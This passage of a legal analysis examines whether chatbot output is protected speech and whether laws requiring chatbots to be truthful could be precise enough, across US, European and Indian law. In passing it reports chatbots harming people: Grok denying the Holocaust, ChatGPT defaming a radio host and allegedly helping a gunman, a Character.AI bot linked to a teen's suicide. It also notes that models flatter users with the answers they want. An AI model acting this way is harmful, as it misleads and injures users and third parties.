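The AI Act of 2024 uses "accuracy" mostly to mean technical performance. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be accurate enough for their purpose and to come with a statement of their accuracy. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk merely because people ask it about politics. For chatbots, the Act mainly requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine and to mark artificial content. Companies that provide the most capable general models must also assess and reduce serious risks, which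 can include large-scale manipulation.

Neither law gives Campact or the publisher in Munich a way to have a false sentence removed. The LG München I observed that, under the AI Act, they could at most complain to a supervisory authority. Both relied instead on ordinary German civil law, much of which predates computers.

### Bans that depend on intent

No European legal system treats a chatbot as a person with intentions, so a rule that depends on what the speaker knew or wanted can apply only if a court finds that a human had the required knowledge or intent.

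| Rule | Does it depend on intent? | What it would take to apply it to a chatbot's false answer |
|---|---|---|
| French crime of denying crimes against humanity | Yes | A person who wanted the denial published or knowingly helped |
| French election order of 2018 | Yes, the spread must be deliberate | Someone using the chatbot to spread the claim, or training it to do so |
| German injunction against a damaging falsehood | No | A company that presents the answer as its own |
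| GDPR accuracy principle | No | Inaccurate data about an identifiable person |
| AI Act ban on deceptive techniques | Not necessarily; a harmful effect can be enough | Deceptive or manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm |

The Munich court explained that injunctions are easier to obtain because German law lets a person demand an end to an unlawful interference even if whoever caused it is not to blame. An injunction prevents further interference and does not punish anyone for the original mistake. The court did, however, give less weight to Google's freedom of opinion because an algorithm had produced the summary, which did not express anyone's conviction.

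Complicity may be hard to prove in the Paris inquiry. Under French law, an accomplice must have knowingly helped with an offence, and it is doubtful that there is any offence when the "speaker" intended nothing. French press law also generally shields companies, but not individuals, from criminal liability for this kind of offence. Prosecutors would do better to look for a human decision. An instruction to question the Holocaust would be powerful evidence of one, but nobody is known to have found such an instruction. The instruction that xAI cites in its Colorado lawsuit, to make politically incorrect claims only if they are well substantiated, is evidence against such a decision.

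The reason for punishment is also weaker when there is no speaker. The Strasbourg court allows states to punish Holocaust denial because it always carries an antisemitic message, but Grok's answer may have come only from a bad pattern in its training data. A defender of the ban can reply that a survivor who reads the post suffers the same injury, and that other readers may believe it. Those harms are a good reason to have the post taken down quickly, but a much weaker reason to send anyone to prison.

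Once someone tells a company about the answer, a court can examine the human choice to leave the denial online or to do nothing to stop the model from repeating it. People could report Grok's post about Auschwitz because it was public, but an answer in a private chat is much less likely to be reported.

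## Whether a model's output is protected speech, and whose right it is

European courts can stop a chatbot from repeating a false answer without having to identify a human speaker. In the United States, the lack of a human speaker raises doubts about whether the First Amendment applies. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so a law that orders it to say poverty has fallen violates the amendment only if the law restricts the freedom of a person or company. That might be the developer who trained the model or the user who asked the question. Some lawyers think such a law restricts nobody's freedom, in which case the government could regulate a chatbot's answers almost as freely as it regulates car brakes.

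### The developer as editor

Like ICLE, Barthold compares a developer's choices about training and refusals to a newspaper editor's (*AI + 1A*, 2026). People blamed Google when Gemini drew Asian Vikings in 2024, and Barthold takes this as evidence that they saw the pictures as the company's own work.

Besides *Moody*, Barthold relies on *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995). The private organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade had accepted almost every applicant but refused a gay group. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Massachusetts could not make them include it, even though the organisers had no single message and did not edit what each group said. Barthold argues that a developer who combines many writers' voices in one model deserves the same protection.

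The parade's organisers at least knew who was marching, but a developer never sees most of its chatbot's answers. Suppose a developer tells the people who rate answers to prefer those that give both the ministry's poverty figure and the economists' objections to it. An answer that gives both carries out the developer's choice. But if the chatbot gives only the ministry's figure because its training text was full of press releases, it is hard to say who chose that answer. Barthold would protect both answers because a human made choices at some point in the process.

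In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden, then a law student at Cornell, avoids this problem by treating the training itself as expression. Özden starts from *303 Creative*, in which the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the website designer Lorie Smith because each wedding site would contain original words and images that conveyed her message.

Özden sees similar expression in how Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude. Anthropic's employees write a long statement of values, which the company calls a constitution. Researchers then make many judgements about how to train Claude on it, such as whether Claude refuses too many requests. The finished work is the model, which carries those values in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

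Under this argument, a court need not decide whether Claude's answers are also Anthropic's speech. This matters if the government wants to run a model itself. If only the answers counted as speech, officials could perhaps order Anthropic to train a propaganda model and hand it over, because the answers would then be the government's speech.

The argument's main weakness is that Colorado had agreed Smith's websites would be expressive, so the Court never had to decide what makes a commercial product expressive. A government would contest that model weights are expressive, since nobody can read them as a message. The argument is also stronger for a company with a written statement of values than for one that simply rewards its model for whatever answers users like.

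The free-speech argument against a law is strongest when a company would have to retrain its model to comply. Özden accepts that a law is easier to defend if the company could comply another way, such as with a software filter. A filter might be enough to stop a chatbot from saying that poverty rose, so a ban on that claim could restrict only the answers and leave the training alone. To challenge the ban, someone would still need a right to give or receive those answers.

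### The user's right to receive an answer

In the early 1960s, a federal law required the post office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont sued after the post office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck the law down 8–0, because people would be afraid to tell officials that they wanted such material.

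Justice Brennan noted in a concurrence that the addressees were asserting their own rights, so the Court did not have to decide whether the foreign senders had any. This makes *Lamont* the most useful precedent for chatbot users. An American who asks a Chinese chatbot about poverty could claim a right to its answer even if neither the model nor its developer had First Amendment rights.

Barthold thinks this is the strongest argument for protecting AI output and uses *Smith v. California* (1959) to extend it to rules aimed at developers. A Los Angeles ordinance punished booksellers for stocking obscene books, even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court reversed a bookseller's conviction because booksellers under such a rule would stock only what they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books. A developer liable for every false answer would be in the same position.

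One supporter of users' rights, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, warns that without those rights the government could limit chatbots to answers that recognise only two genders.

One objection to applying *Lamont* to AI output is that humans wrote the *Peking Review*. Barthold replies that a text matters because of its effect on the reader, whatever its source. The Supreme Court has never had to decide whether this is right, because until recently almost every text had a human author. But the reply fits the Court's reasoning in *Lamont*, which focused on the burden on the reader.

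The right to receive information has limits. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American academics wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, in person. The Court acknowledged their interest but let the government refuse him entry. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), about federal pressure on social media companies, the Court said people could not sue merely because they wanted to read posts that platforms had removed; they needed a specific connection to the speaker. A paying subscriber whose chatbot stopped discussing poverty because of a new law would probably have that connection. If the developer had quietly changed the chatbot after a phone call from an official, the subscriber would also have to prove that the call caused the change.

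### What the court decided in Garcia

Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, one of which imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because users had a right to receive the chatbots' words.

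On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. Courts have long let sellers assert their customers' rights, as when a beer vendor challenged an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. But Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which courts protect, but had not explained how they were alike.

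Conway left open whether AI output is speech, though many people took her ruling to mean that it is not. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, before either side had presented evidence. She also did not consider whether a developer has rights of its own because, as FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) acknowledges, the defendants had raised only the rights of users.

Conway's ruling on product liability was also narrow. She treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not about ideas or expressions within it. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, welcomed the ruling as a chance to hold the company accountable for "a defective product", in a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of any way for users to exclude indecent content. A state could therefore cite *Garcia*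 to defend a rule requiring age checks, but the product ruling would give it little help in defending a rule about what a chatbot says on poverty.

The company asked for permission to appeal immediately, with FIRE's support, but no appeals court ruled on the question. After the parties reported a settlement on 7 January 2026, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed and closed the case (*Order*, 2026). *Garcia* remains a trial judge's provisional view, which other courts may follow or ignore.

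### A choice handed to an algorithm

Conway's doubt rested mainly on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*. Barrett agreed that the First Amendment protects a platform that decides to exclude certain opinions and writes an algorithm to find and remove them, because the algorithm carries out a human choice. She was less sure that a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets it decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output more closely resembled the second case.

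FIRE replies that nobody simply hands the decision to a model, because its developer has trained it to recognise what the developer considers hateful. FIRE also stresses that Barrett spoke only for herself and said only that the answer "might" be different. She was discussing the sorting of other people's posts, not text that a model writes.

Barthold goes further and calls any test of human choice unworkable. Jackson Pollock did not decide where each drop of paint would land, yet the First Amendment protects his paintings. But Pollock could look at a finished canvas before he showed it to anyone, whereas a developer has to release a chatbot before most of its answers exist. The developer can still test a large sample of answers and retrain the model if it dislikes them. The more carefully it does this for answers about politics or poverty, the better its reply to Barrett.

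Her question has influenced social media cases such as *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited it in a challenge to California's limits on personalised feeds for children. The court reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, so it would not block the limits for every platform at once. If courts treat chatbots the same way, a developer may have to show a judge its rating instructions and test results to prove that it made expressive choices. A developer that wants to keep its training secret might rely on its users' rights instead.

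In *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), parents sued over video games that they considered addictive. An Illinois federal judge applied the First Amendment because people had developed the games' algorithms, which generated words and images that their "human creators intended" (quoted in FIRE's brief). That reasoning would cover a chatbot that gives two poverty figures because its developer wanted it to, but it would give less support for protecting an answer that nobody at the company expected.

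### The case for nobody

The most direct argument against protection is that a model does not mean anything by what it writes. In *Does AI have speech rights?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), Anika Collier Navaroli argues that output produced without an intention to communicate is not speech. She draws on a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who described a language model as stitching words together according to probability, without reference to meaning.

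Bender and her colleagues were describing much weaker models. Even if their argument holds for today's models, it shows only that the model is not a speaker. A developer may still have meant to convey something through the model, and the user can still learn something from its output.

The product argument does not depend on what a model can understand. Like a carmaker, a company that designs a chatbot and sells access to it can foresee some of the harm it may do. If the company left out a safeguard that would have prevented an injury, it seems odd to excuse the company from liability because its product works with words.

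Barthold objects that books and films are products too. The law can treat a book as defective if its binding injures someone, but not if its ideas do. This distinction is harder to apply to chatbots, because one change in training can affect both their safety and the opinions they express. Even so, a rule requiring an age check plainly regulates the product, while a rule about the correct explanation for a fall in poverty regulates ideas.

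FIRE adds that if output is not speech, it cannot be defamatory, because defamation requires someone to make a false statement. Courts hearing defamation cases about chatbots have assumed that the chatbots' words are statements. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI two days before Conway's decision. In July 2026 Google failed to get a similar case dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

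These cases do not settle the constitutional question, because a court could compensate people for false output under product law instead. But they create a problem for developers, because a company that claims its chatbot's answers as its own editorial work in one case will find it harder to deny responsibility for them in another.

### Who can go to court

Even if a chatbot's output is speech, the company that makes it may not be able to claim First Amendment protection. In 2020, in its second ruling on the anti-prostitution pledge, the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett asked whether this might also affect a company with American staff if executives abroad decide which views it spreads. A Chinese developer could therefore struggle to challenge an American truth mandate, but its American users could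 sue under *Lamont*.

Nationality matters more in India, because Article 19 protects only citizens. In *X Corp v. Union of India*, the social media company X challenged Sahyog, a portal the Home Ministry launched in 2024. Ministries and police forces use it to tell platforms to remove unlawful content. A platform that ignores a notice risks losing its Section 79 immunity. X argued that the government could order removals only through the Section 69A blocking procedure, which the Supreme Court had upheld in *Shreya Singhal*.

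Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court rejected the challenge on 24 September 2025. According to SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights group that opposes the ruling, he held that X could not claim free speech under Article 19 because it is an American company. He also would not let X use Article 14, which covers foreigners too, to bring what was really a free-speech claim. He thought *Shreya Singhal* did not control the newer rules on intermediaries.

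OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are American companies, so if India barred their chatbots from questioning the official poverty figure, the companies might have to argue that the rule was arbitrary for reasons unrelated to speech, or that it went beyond the Act under which the government made it. The second argument helped defeat the fact-check unit, but it would not work against a ban that Parliament itself passed.

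Nagaprasanna also rejected X's claim that its platform runs without human involvement. He considered algorithms extensions of the judgement of the people who design and train them. American developers would welcome that reasoning as support for their own speech rights, but he used it only to hold X responsible for what its algorithms did.

Indian citizens can bring the claim that a foreign developer cannot. India's Supreme Court held in a 1995 case about cricket broadcasts that Article 19(1)(a) includes a right to receive information, so an Indian economist who uses a chatbot to find and test arguments could challenge a chatbot rule. This is compatible with Justice Chandurkar's view that there is no "right to truth", because a right to hear an argument does not require the state to certify that the argument is true.

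An Indian AI company would also need a citizen to sue alongside it, because Indian courts do not treat companies as citizens. In *Bennett Coleman v. Union of India* (1973), newspaper companies joined with shareholders and editors to challenge limits on newsprint, and the case could proceed because of the shareholders' and editors' own rights. The Indian founder of a chatbot company could presumably join its lawsuit in the same way.

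It is less certain how closely a court would consider such people's arguments if a foreign company had started the case. DIGIPUB, an association of 92 digital news publishers, joined X's case and argued that its members had rights under Article 19 even if X did not. SFLC.in criticises the court for not answering that argument. Users would do better to file their own petition, as Kamra did. X announced on 29 September 2025 that it would appeal, but no ruling on an appeal is known.

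Companies of any nationality can rely on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), the Strasbourg court let a company that sold satellite dishes rely on Article 10 when Switzerland stopped it from showing a Soviet television programme at a trade fair. In *Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), the court found that Russia had violated Google's freedom of expression by penalising it over content on YouTube. An American developer could therefore challenge a European truth mandate in its own name. But judges might give its freedom less weight when an algorithm wrote the text, as they did in Google's case in Munich.

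### What each answer means for a truth mandate

Whether the right belongs to the developer or the user matters most when a government requires a claim instead of banning one. If a law makes every chatbot add the official figure to its answers about poverty, the developer can object that the state is forcing it to convey the state's message. The user still gets the chatbot's original answer along with the official figure, so the user's loss is harder to identify. The user has a stronger claim if the required statement is misleading or if developers respond by avoiding the subject.

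| Whose right is it? | A ban on saying that poverty rose | A duty to add the official figure |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's | Restricts the company's speech, so the government must probably pass strict scrutiny | Compels speech, unless the figure counts as a factual and uncontroversial disclosure about the company's product |
| The user's | Keeps information from the user, so the government must probably pass strict scrutiny | Harder to challenge, because the user still gets the rest of the answer |
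| Nobody's | Needs only a reasonable purpose, though the wording could still be too vague | The same |

A court can recognise both the developer's right to speak and the user's right to receive information, as it does for a newspaper and its readers. The user's right is the firmer basis for challenging a rule that bans a model from saying something, because it does not depend on how much the developer controlled a particular answer. A developer with a written policy on political questions has a better case than the user against a rule that requires the model to make a particular claim.

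The view that nobody has a right in a model's output is hardest to accept when the output is about politics or history. It would let a government order every chatbot to praise its record on poverty, as long as the order was clear and had some plausible purpose. A judge who worries about dangerous chatbots does not have to adopt this view, since the court in *Garcia* separated the design of the app from the ideas in it.

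A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is probably the best chance of an early appellate ruling. A widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, and has argued in federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). An appeal from a Florida federal court would go to the Eleventh Circuit, which would also have heard any appeal in *Garcia*. That court has twice struck down limits on what doctors or therapists may say to patients, on the principle that "speech is speech".

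But OpenAI has also asked a Florida federal court to throw out a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A judge who agreed could dismiss the case without deciding whether ChatGPT's output is protected speech. A court could also deny protection to output that helps someone plan a killing without deciding whether output that misdescribes poverty is protected, because the two are very different.

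xAI's suspended lawsuit against Colorado raises the developer's right more directly, but Colorado has repealed the duty that xAI said would force it to retrain Grok. Only the Supreme Court could settle the question for the whole country, and neither case is close to reaching it.

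## Whether "false" can be defined precisely enough

A developer that must keep its chatbot from giving false answers about poverty needs to know which answers count as false. American courts strike down vague laws even when the laws don't affect speech, so a truth mandate has to be reasonably clear whether or not anyone has a speech right in the chatbot's output. If someone does, the mandate has to be even clearer.

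### How clear a law on speech must be

In April 1969 about 200 people demonstrated outside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, over its treatment of black students. Police arrested Richard Grayned and others under an ordinance against wilfully making a noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court explained that, besides causing unfair surprise and arbitrary enforcement, vague laws that touch on speech lead people to avoid saying many things the laws do not forbid.

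The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, although "tends to disturb" sounds almost as vague as "annoying" in *Coates*. It read the ordinance to cover only wilful noise that demonstrably interfered with normal school activity. A judge can determine whether a lesson had to stop, but has no similar event to look for when applying a ban on misleading answers about poverty.

In *NAACP v. Button* (1963), the Supreme Court explained why laws that restrict speech must be especially clear. Virginia had widened its ban on soliciting legal business to cover lawyers working with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that was urging black parents to sue for desegregated schools. The Court ruled for the NAACP, partly because officials could use such broad wording against unpopular causes. It demanded "precision of regulation", and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier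 Foundation now demand the same of the FTC.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) limits this demand. Federal law forbids giving "training" or "expert advice or assistance" to groups the government has designated as terrorist. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, to settle disputes peacefully under international law. It argued that the statute's terms were vague, and lost 6–3. The Court said that even rules on expression need not be perfectly clear, and that teaching someone a specific skill is plainly training. If a law clearly covers someone's conduct, that person cannot challenge it as vague on the ground that its application to others is unclear.

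A company that set its chatbot to misquote the official poverty rate would probably lose a vagueness challenge to a ban on "false" answers, even if the ban were unclear about other answers. It could still argue that the ban was overbroad, because an overbreadth challenge can rest on the ban's effect on other people's speech.

### California's rule on scientific consensus

California's AB 2098 is one of the few American laws that have tried to define falsehood on a disputed scientific subject, and two federal judges disagreed about whether it succeeded. From January 2023, the law let the state's medical boards discipline doctors who gave patients misinformation about covid-19. It defined misinformation as false information "contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus contrary to the standard of care". It covered only treatment and advice, not doctors' public statements.

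On 28 December 2022, in *McDonald v. Lawson*, Judge Fred Slaughter of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to block the law. He read the definition as requiring a board to prove separately that the information was demonstrably false, that it contradicted a scientific consensus, and that giving it fell below the standard of a competent colleague. The state conceded that a doctor could not contradict a consensus that was unclear.

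Four weeks later, in *Høeg v. Newsom*, Judge William Shubb blocked the law for a different group of doctors. Some of them had told patients about flaws in vaccine research or advised particular patients against wearing masks. Shubb let one of the doctors, Azadeh Khatibi, sue as a patient who wanted to hear her own doctors' views. That ruling would help a chatbot's users bring a similar case.

Shubb found that "scientific consensus" had no settled meaning in medicine. The statute did not specify whether it meant agreement among practising doctors, researchers or public health officials, or whether they had to agree in California or worldwide. It also did not specify how large a majority was enough, or how recent it had to be. Courts had treated professional bodies, federal agencies and even single studies as evidence of a consensus. The state's experts offered no definition, and at the hearing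 its lawyer declined to say what specific conduct the law might prohibit.

California replied that scientists clearly agree on some things, such as that apples contain sugar and that a virus causes measles. But AB 2098 concerned covid-19, which scientists had studied for only a few years, and accepted conclusions about it had sometimes changed within months.

"Standard of care" is a familiar idea in negligence law, but Shubb could not work out how the phrase fitted into the definition, because the legislature had put neither "and" nor a comma before it. He also thought the standard applies to the care a doctor provides, not to information.

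The judges' most important disagreement was over the word "false". Slaughter's reasoning is logical, because adding a vague condition to a clear one can only make a law narrower. But it works only if "false" is clear without relying on "consensus". Shubb doubted that it was, because a board that considered a question settled would be unlikely to accept that the answer might be untrue. He was probably right about much of the covid debate. But a board could use a laboratory test to check whether apples contain sugar, without asking what other scientists thought.

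California repealed the provision effective January 2024, and the Ninth Circuit then dismissed the challenge as moot, so no appeals court decided which judge was right. A similar rule for chatbots would probably be even vaguer, because the standard of care describes what a doctor owes a patient and would do little to narrow a software company's duties.

The boards can still discipline doctors for repeated negligence. Shubb refused to block that power in *Kory v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024), where the challenge this time was on free-speech grounds. He thought discussing the pros and cons of ivermectin for covid-19 might be speech, but telling a patient to take ten milligrams a day for a week could be treatment, which the state may regulate. On 20 April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mealey's, 2026, *Supreme Court Will Not Review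 California's COVID-19 Doctor Misinformation Statute*). Jaffe, the plaintiffs' lawyer, writes in *The Supreme Court Denied Cert in Kory v. Bonta* (2026) that this was not a ruling on the merits and that *Chiles* had already given his side what it needed.

*Chiles v. Salazar* weakens Slaughter's view that AB 2098 mainly regulated conduct, and it also makes a more precise definition of consensus less useful. California could have defined the consensus as whatever federal health guidance said on a given date, which would have removed most of the vagueness. But Justice Gorsuch wrote that medical consensus "is not static" and cannot limit what professionals may say in future. He noted that American psychiatrists once officially classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Under the reasoning he rejected, a state could at that time have forbidden counsellors to tell gay clients that nothing was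 wrong with them.

### Three wordings under three sets of rules

AB 2098 failed because of the word "consensus". Governments have since tried other wordings, but courts in different legal systems can disagree on whether the same wording is acceptable.

| Wording | United States | India | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fake, false or misleading", as an official unit decides | Probably fails: officials choose the standard, and it applies to criticism of the government | Failed in Bombay: undefined words, and no permitted ground | Probably fails: too little protection against arbitrary use |
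| Undisclosed steering towards "ideological objectives" at the expense of accuracy | Doubtful as a test of answers; safer for a specific false advertisement | No permitted ground for policing answers; the state may ban deceptive advertising | Protecting consumers is a legitimate aim, but companies could not easily foresee what is "ideological" |
| Manifestly false claims that threaten an election | Fairly clear about falsity, less so about the threat; strict scrutiny would still apply | Fair elections are not one of the eight grounds | Upheld in France on a narrow reading; no Strasbourg ruling on it is known |

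The words "false" and "misleading" can be workable legal standards. American juries decide whether a statement was false in libel cases, and the FTC has pursued misleading advertisements for decades. Those cases involve a particular statement, a customer or victim it affects, and a hearing with evidence from both sides. India's fact-check unit would have used the same words without any of these, and the Bombay court's objection to the unit's discretion resembles the American objection in *Coates*. The European Court of Human Rights often accepts general words that courts have interpreted, but it also expects a law to protect people from arbitrary officials.

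Deleting "misleading" would have improved the Indian rule most, because a true statement can mislead. A chatbot might quote the official poverty rate correctly but leave out that the ministry had changed its survey. The ministry and its critics would argue about whether the omission matters.

The French formula avoids many close calls by covering only claims whose falsity is both demonstrable and manifest. A judge can examine whether someone spread the claim deliberately, through fake accounts or paid promotion, without deciding whether it is true. An American court would count the intent requirement in the law's favour. The required risk to the election is the weak part, because Judge Mendez found California's similar language about a candidate's prospects too vague. Requiring the risk to be "manifest" excludes some speculation but leaves judges without a standard for measuring it.

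A Polish case shows why the French conditions on falsity matter. Polish election law let candidates ask a court to rule within 24 hours on "untrue" campaign information. In *Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019), the Strasbourg court reviewed a Polish court order that a local candidate stop distributing a booklet criticising local officials. It accepted that states may act quickly against false campaign claims, but found a violation of free expression because the Polish courts had treated his criticism as lies without giving adequate reasons.

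Under Indian law, a court can unseat a winning candidate who published a false statement about a rival's character without believing it to be true. In 1954 the Supreme Court upheld such rules because it saw them as conditions for holding office, not limits on speech. That reasoning would not help the government against an AI developer, because a developer does not hold office.

The FTC's wording has the opposite weakness to the French wording. It gives companies some protection, because disclosure cures the deception and honest errors are exempt, but its central terms are loose. The agency concedes in a footnote that the line on bias "may be difficult to draw". A company would probably have to wait for an enforcement case to challenge the wording, because a policy statement is not binding. The FTC could then reply that the ban on deceptive practices is more than 80 years old and that many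 decisions explain it. That argument works well for a false claim about training, but less well for a tilted answer. *Finley* suggests that similar wording may be acceptable in a purchasing contract.

Courts might treat an Indian version similarly. In *Tata Press v. MTNL* (1995), India's Supreme Court protected advertising as speech but left the state free to ban deceptive advertisements. The state could use that power against a company that lied about how it had trained its chatbot, but it would need one of the eight grounds to regulate the chatbot's answers on poverty.

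### No neutral model to return to

To show that a developer sacrificed accuracy to ideology, the FTC needs some idea of what an accurate answer would have been. The law firm ZwillGen (2026) argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* that the agency wrongly assumes a model is accurate until someone interferes with it. The firm says a model becomes more reliable only because developers train it to be.

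ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. None of these lists is wrong, and it would be hard to say which developer had suppressed the best answer. Models also tend to give users the answers they want to hear. Training a model to resist this may count as making its answers more accurate or as overriding what users want, and the FTC's draft does not specify which.

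Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for some AI systems, such as medical software whose diagnoses can be checked against known cases. They think its meaning is less clear for software that judges job applicants. They call the concept incoherent when applied to a chatbot's behaviour as a whole, because a chatbot, like a search engine, chooses among countless possible responses.

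A 2024 study by the researcher David Rozado does not establish that a model that has not yet gone through post-training could serve as a regulator's neutral standard. Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, ten times each, and most of the tests placed most of the chatbots left of centre. Five models without the usual post-training showed no such lean, but random answers also tend to score near the centre, and these models answered so incoherently that Rozado called the result inconclusive.

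In *Assessing Political Bias in AI Systems* (2026), Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock warn that even if a developer hires a representative cross-section of people to rate answers, the model will probably reproduce the norms of their society at that time. The three groups quote this warning. Rozado and Tetlock also distinguish a model's viewpoint preferences from its epistemic integrity, a distinction that would help the FTC. A chatbot might favour higher welfare benefits and still report the poverty rate correctly and present the best arguments against raising benefits.

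The critics are right that no neutral model exists, but the FTC could sometimes compare the same model before and after a particular round of training instead. If the model listed the right Olympic medallists before and the wrong ones afterwards, the training made the answer worse. If the model only began to mention minorities more often when discussing poverty, the comparison would show that its answers had changed, but not that they had become wrong.

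### What tests can measure

Testers can measure accuracy best when each question has one short answer. OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, contains 4,326 such questions. Each needed an answer that would not change over time and that two people agreed on independently. When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, 94.4% of the responses matched the agreed answers, and OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. Google researchers published a corrected set of 1,000 questions in 2025, partly because some of the original answers were wrong.

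Even on these questions, "accurate" could mean giving more right answers or giving fewer wrong ones. The questions were deliberately hard. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38% correctly and 61% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and 36% incorrectly, and declined 35%. Both models are long out of date, but developers still have to decide when a model should guess and when it should admit that it does not know, and a law that required only "accuracy" would not settle that.

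Most tests measure something harder to define. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 tests of language models, from papers presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, to see whether the tests measured what their designers claimed. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covered tests of every kind, including coding and reasoning, so these figures do not show how good tests of truthfulness are.

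Uncertainty matters a great deal when a law sets a pass mark. Suppose a law requires chatbots to answer 90% of factual questions correctly, and a chatbot gets 178 out of 200 right, or 89%. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points either way, so the regulator could not tell whether the chatbot would pass or fail on a larger set of similar questions.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a further check. If several tests measure the same ability, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others, and the scores should not simply track some different ability. Tests of political bias could easily fail this check. A questionnaire might rank one chatbot as the most biased, while readers who compared the chatbots' answers picked another. A court would have to decide what "bias" meant before it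 could use either result.

The three groups think such tests are not yet good enough for governments to require, but would accept them as evidence for claims that a developer already makes. This use is much easier because the developer has chosen what to promise. If it advertises a 90% score on a named test, the FTC can check whether the model got that score without deciding whether the test measures truth.

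### A rule limited to checkable answers

A legislature could avoid many of these problems by covering only questions with checkable answers, such as what poverty rate the ministry published last year. The rule would then leave out questions that nobody can look up in the same way, such as whether poverty has really fallen or whether the government deserves the credit.

The law would have to say which questions are checkable. A ban on false answers to "easily verifiable" questions would raise much the same difficulties as a "scientific consensus" standard, because people could disagree about who has to verify the answer and from which source. A list would be clearer. It might include the date and place of an election, the maximum dose on a medicine's approved label, and the figures in a named official publication. American courts would very probably find such a list precise enough.

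With a list like this, a judge would only have to decide whether the chatbot quoted the ministry's poverty figure correctly, not whether the figure is true. The chatbot could still add that outside economists distrust the survey. If the law instead required the chatbot to present the figure as the true poverty rate, the ministry would again have the power to settle the dispute.

Officials can also choose an unreliable source on scientific questions. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that the best evidence shows vaccines do not cause autism. But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now says that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", as Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out. A rule requiring chatbots to follow the agency on vaccines would be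 clear, but it would make their answers less accurate.

A clear rule could still fail for other reasons. In the United States, a ban on misstating the maximum dose of a medicine would regulate speech by its content. In *Chiles*, Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote that a content-based law that did not favour a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". That opinion could help a state defend the ban, as could Justice Breyer's approach to easily verifiable facts in *Alvarez*. India's government would find the ban harder to defend, because health is not one of the eight grounds for restricting speech. Health is a legitimate aim under the European Convention, so the outcome at the European Court of Human Rights would probably depend on whether the rule was proportionate.

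The rule would also have to allow for mistakes. Nobody can guarantee that a chatbot will quote every figure correctly in millions of conversations. If developers were liable for each error, even a clear law could lead them to make their chatbots avoid the subject. The legislature could limit liability to errors that a developer knew about and made no reasonable effort to correct. That would protect careful developers but leave many wrong answers unpenalized, because developers seldom learn of a mistake in a private chat.

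## Whether rules on training and filtering restrain speech in advance

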